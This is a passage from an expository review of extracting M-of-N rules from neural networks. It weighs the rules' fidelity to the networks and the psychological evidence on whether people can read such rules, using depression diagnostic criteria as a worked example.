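However, a network can be hard to understand even when each of its units is readable. Wurm notes that any Boolean circuit, the kind of circuit inside a computer chip, can be translated efficiently into such a network. The network could therefore multiply two large numbers, and a reader could understand every unit without seeing that the network does multiplication. Wurm's results are theoretical and include no experiments with extracted rules.

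*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) also restricts the units, but reads them as formulas in a many-valued logic, where a statement can be partly true, rather than as M-of-N rules. It directly criticises Towell and Shavlik's approach, arguing that approximating a network after training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". When all the units in its own networks meet certain conditions, the formula represents the network exactly. Otherwise, the method approximates the network with a formula and measures how similar the two are.

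The criticism is fair for most of the networks in this section. Wherever anyone measured fidelity for the whole network, the rules disagreed with the network on 4% to 14% of test cases. But the criticism is too strong as a general claim, because in some MONKS trials the network and MofN's rules both classified all 432 robots correctly, and so agreed on every one.

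## Evidence on whether people can read M-of-N rules

Rules can match a network closely and still be hard for a person to follow. In the abstract of their 1993 paper, Towell and Shavlik listed MofN's rules being "human comprehensible" among the four main results of their tests. However, they did not test the rules on human readers, and based this claim on the size of the rules and their own impressions from reading them.

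### What Towell and Shavlik measured

Towell and Shavlik called understandability an ill-defined concept and looked at whole rule sets and individual rules. They compared each whole set with the domain theory that its network started from. MofN's sets were about as compact as the theory, so Towell and Shavlik judged them likely to be easy to understand. They thought SUBSET's sets of over 300 rules were much less likely to be easy to understand, although they noted that many expert systems written by hand were larger.

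For individual rules, they counted antecedents and cited George Miller's 1956 paper on the "magical number seven, plus or minus two", which concerns how many items people can hold in short-term memory. They concluded that the average rule from either method was well within the limits of human comprehension. But individual rules can be longer than the average. The promoter rule with ten letters exceeds Miller's range, and Craven's NETtalk rules averaged 38 conditions. Miller's limit is also an indirect measure of whether people can read a rule, because someone with the rule on the page can check its conditions one at a time and only has to remember a running count.

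Towell and Shavlik knew that more than length makes a rule hard to read. They cited psychological work showing that negated antecedents make a rule harder to evaluate, and added that weights make it harder still. They did not try to estimate either effect, but charted the number of positive and negated antecedents in an average rule. By these counts, the programs that don't use a network had the simplest rules.

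They also conceded that a single SUBSET rule is often easier to understand than a single MofN rule. MofN's advantage is in the whole set of rules, because SUBSET produces many more and they can be repetitive. For example, the rule "at least 3 of 5" replaces ten conjunctions of three conditions each. A reader can reject a conjunction as soon as one condition fails, but has to keep count to apply the M-of-N rule. However, if only two of the five conditions hold, the reader can reject the M-of-N rule after at most five checks, while a reader of the list has to reject all ten conjunctions.

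Whether an M-of-N rule or a list of conjunctions is easier to read therefore depends on the reader's purpose. Craven's reasons for wanting a readable model include checking whether to trust it and explaining its answer for a single case. One short conjunction may be enough to explain a single case, because that does not require a complete description of the model. Checking everything a unit responds to requires the whole list, and the M-of-N rule has a clear advantage there.

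Towell and Shavlik also defended the "somewhat murky" promoter rules by comparing them to biologists' weight matrices. This comparison supports the weighted-sum rules more than the M-of-N rules, which don't give each letter its own score. It suggests that biologists could read such rules, but not that other people could. At the end of the paper, they wrote that they were "not completely satisfied" with how comprehensible the rules were. They hoped to make them clearer by presenting them differently, changing the algorithm or changing the training.

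### Short descriptions that are hard to use

Researchers have continued to measure the size of extracted rules instead of testing whether people can read them. Craven stated that his experiments assumed that syntactic complexity was a good indicator of comprehensibility. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and defined comprehensibility as the ability to understand rules, measured by the number of rules and their length.

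These two numbers can give opposite impressions of an M-of-N rule. Craven printed a typical tree that TREPAN had extracted from a network for recognising protein-coding DNA. The tree looks simple because it has only two tests. The first requires at least 11 of 13 conditions to hold, and the second requires at least 14 of 28. Each condition is the presence or absence of a particular three-letter word in the sequence, and 25 of the 41 conditions are negated. Writing out the second test as conjunctions would take about 40 million rules, so the M-of-N form is far more compact. But a reader would still have trouble saying what kind of sequence passes it.

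Craven's symbol count gives this tree a size of 41 instead of 2, and he warned that counting tests alone does not control for their complexity. He thought that M-of-N tests often made trees more comprehensible, but one of his suggestions for simplifying extracted trees was to expand the M-of-N expressions. This makes sense for a short rule such as "2 of 3", where the three conjunctions may be easier to understand than the count, but "14 of 28" would expand into far too many conjunctions to read.

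Even a rule of moderate length can be hard to understand. The first rule in Craven's example tree for heart disease classifies a patient as healthy if at least four of ten conditions hold. Most of the conditions are reassuring, such as a normal exercise test, but one is high fasting blood sugar, which a doctor would normally regard as a warning sign. A reader can easily apply the rule without understanding why that condition is on the list.

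### How people learn logical rules

Towell and Shavlik cited an experimental study by the psychologists Ulric Neisser and Paul Weene, *Hierarchies in Concept Attainment* (1962), and so did Craven. Neisser and Weene showed that some rules are harder to learn than others even when they are about the same attributes, and grouped the rules into three levels. The table shows seven rules used in experiments of this type. Each combines two attributes, A and B, and the last column translates it into M-of-N form.

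| Rule | When it holds | As a single M-of-N rule |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | A and B | 2 of {A, B} |
| Disjunction | A or B, or both | 1 of {A, B} |
| Conjunctive absence | neither A nor B | 2 of {not A, not B} |
| Exclusion | A but not B | 2 of {A, not B} |
| Conditional | B, or not A | 1 of {not A, B} |
| Biconditional | both or neither | impossible |
| Exclusive disjunction | exactly one of A and B | impossible |

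In a typical experiment, people know which attributes matter and have to work out from examples how the rule combines them. Conjunctions are usually the easiest to learn, followed by disjunctions, conditionals and biconditionals. Researchers had replicated this order at least a dozen times by the early 1970s. In another experiment, pairs worked together on five rules. They found conjunctions easiest, followed by conjunctive absence, exclusion, biconditionals and exclusive disjunctions, and the order was the same on all five measures of performance.

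These results count against judging a rule's difficulty by its number of antecedents. All seven rules mention the same two attributes, so a count would rate them as equally difficult, but people find some harder than others. The order of difficulty is fairly favourable to M-of-N rules, because no single M-of-N rule can express the hardest rules in either list. The second MONKS concept, "exactly two of six", belongs with these harder rules, because even in M-of-N form the reader has to combine "at least two" with "not at least three".

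However, the experiments did not include any rule that requires counting, because such a rule needs at least three attributes, as in "2 of 3". We cannot tell from the results for "and" and "or" whether people would find "2 of 3" harder than both or between them in difficulty.

The experiments also measured learning from examples rather than reading. The order of difficulty can change even between two learning tasks. When people know a rule's form and must discover which attributes it uses, they sometimes find biconditionals no harder than disjunctions. Someone reading an extracted rule already has both the form and the attributes, so the difficulty of discovering them may matter little.

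Experiments on the number of attributes are also limited as evidence about reading, because learners have to search for the relevant attributes, while an extracted rule lists them. Walker and Bourne found in 1961 that errors rose at an increasing rate with the number of relevant attributes, and that the effect depended on the number of irrelevant ones. If reading works the same way, one rule with 28 conditions could be harder than seven rules with four conditions each.

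### Categories without a defining feature

Psychologists have also studied family-resemblance categories, which are much closer to M-of-N rules. Members of such a category tend to share features, but no single feature is necessary for membership. "At least 3 of 4" has this structure, since a member can lack any one of the four features. The M-of-N rule still defines the category exactly, but with a count instead of a list of required features.

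*Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction* (Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson, 1987) reported seven experiments on when people prefer to sort items into categories by family resemblance. Craven cites this work as evidence that people prefer simple concepts. *A Two-stage Categorization Model of Family Resemblance Sorting* (Ahn and Medin, 1989) proposed that people start making categories by looking for a single defining feature and form their first groups around it.

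Relying on a single feature is tempting because it can classify most cases correctly with less attention. Suppose ten cards vary on four features, each present or absent. Five cards have at least three of the features and belong to one category, and the other five have at most one and belong to the other. Sorting by the first feature alone puts eight of the ten cards in the right category. The rule "at least 3 of 4" sorts all ten correctly, but it requires attention to every feature. A reader could take the same shortcut with an extracted rule by remembering one striking condition and forgetting that the others count equally.

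There is also evidence that people handle family resemblance well. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis found that people's ratings of how typical an item was of an everyday category correlated strongly with how widely other members shared its attributes. In experiments with artificial categories, learning was easier with greater family resemblance within a category and less overlap with contrasting categories. Some theories of concepts propose that people add up an item's weighted features and accept it as a member when the total reaches a threshold, which is almost the same calculation a network unit performs. Critics argue, however, that similarity is only part of what people know about a category.

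If people think about categories this way, M-of-N rules may fit their concepts better than lists of conjunctions do. But someone who recognises birds by adding up features may not find a written rule about feathers, beaks and wings any easier to read. The findings on typicality also suggest that readers could misunderstand a rule such as "at least 3 of 5". They may think a case that meets all five conditions is a better example than one that meets only three, although the rule gives the same answer for both.

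In the experiments described here, participants had to learn or construct categories. To test readability directly, researchers could give one group an M-of-N rule and another group the equivalent conjunctions, so that only the form differed. They could then compare how quickly and accurately the groups classified new cases, predicted the effect of changing one condition, and noticed a condition that did not belong. Comparing rules from two different learning programs would be less informative, because the rules would also differ in content.

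### Five of nine symptoms

Doctors use an M-of-N rule to diagnose major depression. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists nine symptoms, including depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, disturbed sleep, fatigue and difficulty concentrating. A patient must have at least five of them during the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impairment, among other requirements.

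There are 256 ways to have five or more of the nine symptoms. In 29 of these, the patient has neither of the two main symptoms, depressed mood and loss of interest, so 227 combinations meet the symptom requirement. Writing this requirement as a list of conjunctions would take 105 rules of five symptoms each. The manual's version needs only two short M-of-N clauses: at least five of the nine symptoms, and at least one of the two main ones.

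The example shows that experts can adopt a rule of this form as a working standard, and it is hard to imagine them using the 105 conjunctions instead. It does not show how accurately they apply the rule or how well they understand its consequences. For instance, two patients with five symptoms each can both meet the requirement and have only one symptom in common. This is easy to miss when reading the short rule, but someone comparing the conjunctions would see it immediately.

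The depression rule is also easier to read than many rules extracted from a network. Its nine conditions are symptoms that doctors chose because they already found them meaningful. None is negated, and all count equally towards the required five. Most of the promoter site rules still had weights, and their conditions were letters at numbered positions. A doctor knows what depression is before reading the criteria, but the name on an MofN rule can mislead if training has greatly changed the unit's meaning. Towell and Shavlik recommended that the system at least flag such rules for review.
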